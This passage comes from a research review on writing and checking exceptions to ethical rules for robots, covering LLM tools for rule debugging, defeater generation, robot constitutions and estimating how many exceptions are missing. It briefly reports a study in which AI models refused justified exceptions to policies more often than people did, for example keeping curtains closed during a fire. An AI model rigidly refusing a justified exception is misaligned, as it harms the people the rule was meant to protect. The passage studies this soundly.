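For nine systems, the model proposed 103 relations, and the reviewers judged 53 correct. The accepted relations revealed 13 new problems: six rules that could never apply without a conflict and seven redundant rules. Results varied widely between systems. The reviewers accepted six relations and rejected 19 for the self-driving car, and the model proposed none for the dressing robot. The reviewers were co-authors, but the team kept them separate from the people who developed the method.

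Each of these relations connects two terms that the rules already use, and none is a new exception. This method therefore could not suggest an exception for a fire outside if the team had never mentioned fire.

A later tool also works with existing rules. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, describe a program that passes SLEECVAL's conflict reports to a language model. The model explains the conflict in plain English and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried it on rules with planted faults:

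| Rules for | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| The cooking robot | 4 of 4 repaired in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 repaired in 25 minutes |
| A forest-monitoring drone | 4 of 4 repaired in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 repaired in 25 minutes |

The tool appears to save time, but both groups used the model in their first session and worked without it in their second, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference. The test also counted a repair as a success if it removed the conflict, even if the remaining rule was wrong.

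Research on safety arguments comes closer to a search for missing exceptions. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and its defeaters are doubts that begin with "unless". For the claim that a drone has enough charge for its mission, one defeater is "unless the battery monitor is inaccurate". *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every defeater. The study compared the model's answers with 103 defeaters that experts had written for a protection system at the Large Hadron Collider and 20 for a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%.

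The model also produced five plausible defeaters for the drone that the experts had not listed. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging interference such as birds, which do attack drones. Other suggestions were far-fetched, and the model did poorly where an expert had questioned an unstated assumption, such as whether a system was monitoring the right signal. These defeaters cast doubt on factual claims. A model that can generate reasons why a battery might run out may be less reliable at identifying when privacy should give way, because that depends on values as well as on knowing what can happen.

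*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to rules for robots. A "constitution" in the paper is a list of rules in ordinary English that the model controlling a robot receives with its instructions. In one of the paper's methods, a model invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule, and repeats. People judged which instructions were undesirable, and amending one constitution raised its agreement with their judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%.

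This is an automated search for counterexamples, and it could plausibly find the case of the fire. But the amendments tended to make the rules more general, so the result resembles Väyrynen's approach more than a long chain of exceptions. A general rule also leaves more to the model that applies it, and Sermanet and colleagues found that long, prescriptive constitutions held up better when that model was compromised. Their best result was 84.3% agreement, or about one disagreement in six cases. Both this study and the one by Gohar and colleagues used models that newer ones have surpassed, so current models may well do better.

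A designer could also leave the "unless" unfinished, as Hart's judges do, and let a model decide each case as it arises. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared models from four developers with 303 people in situations where following a policy strictly seemed harmful or impractical. The models refused exceptions more often than the people did. The burning shed is such a case, and a model that behaved the same way would keep the curtains closed.

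Models can also apply a written exception when they shouldn't. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), they often do this because one phrase resembles the exception's condition, even though the rest of the context shows that the condition isn't met. But *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tested documented exceptions to professional rules, found that models failed to apply a valid exception in only 3.5% of the relevant responses and applied an invalid one in only 1.3%. The tasks differ too much to show whether models have improved.

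*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports that models reviewing rules also missed faults of meaning as the number of rules grew, and recommends never using a model's review in place of a sound formal check. It would be sensible to have a model propose exceptions, people choose among them, and a checker look for conflicts. None of these studies tested that combination on SLEEC rules, so it is unknown how many exceptions a model would add to those that experts find.

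### Would another team write the same exceptions?

If two teams independently wrote the same exceptions for the same robot, that would be some evidence that the list was nearly complete. The closest thing to such a test is in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*. A philosopher and a psychologist formed one team, and a lawyer and a doctor the other. Both wrote rules for a phone app that tracks lung disease and for a robot that helps people with dementia:

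| System | Philosopher and psychologist | Lawyer and doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 19 rules, without guidance | 28 rules, with guidance and a checker |
| Dementia robot | 26 rules, with guidance and a checker | 57 rules, with guidance only |

The numbers differ widely, but so do the methods. The set of 57 rules also contained many conflicts and 12 redundancies, so its size exaggerates how much it covers. The researchers chose not to compare the rules' content because the teams had different professional backgrounds, so the study does not show whether the lawyer and doctor thought of exceptions that the philosopher and psychologist missed.

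A direct comparison could also provide the kind of stopping criterion that Calinescu and colleagues want. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate how many faults remain after two people inspect a program. If one team finds *a* exceptions, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 exceptions to the curtain rule, with six in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing.

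The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every exception is equally easy to think of. In practice, both teams will think of the undressed user, and both may miss the fire. This overlap makes the list look more complete than it is. To find out how much the estimate misses, researchers would also need to record the situations that robots encounter in people's homes and count those in which the rules gave the wrong answer.
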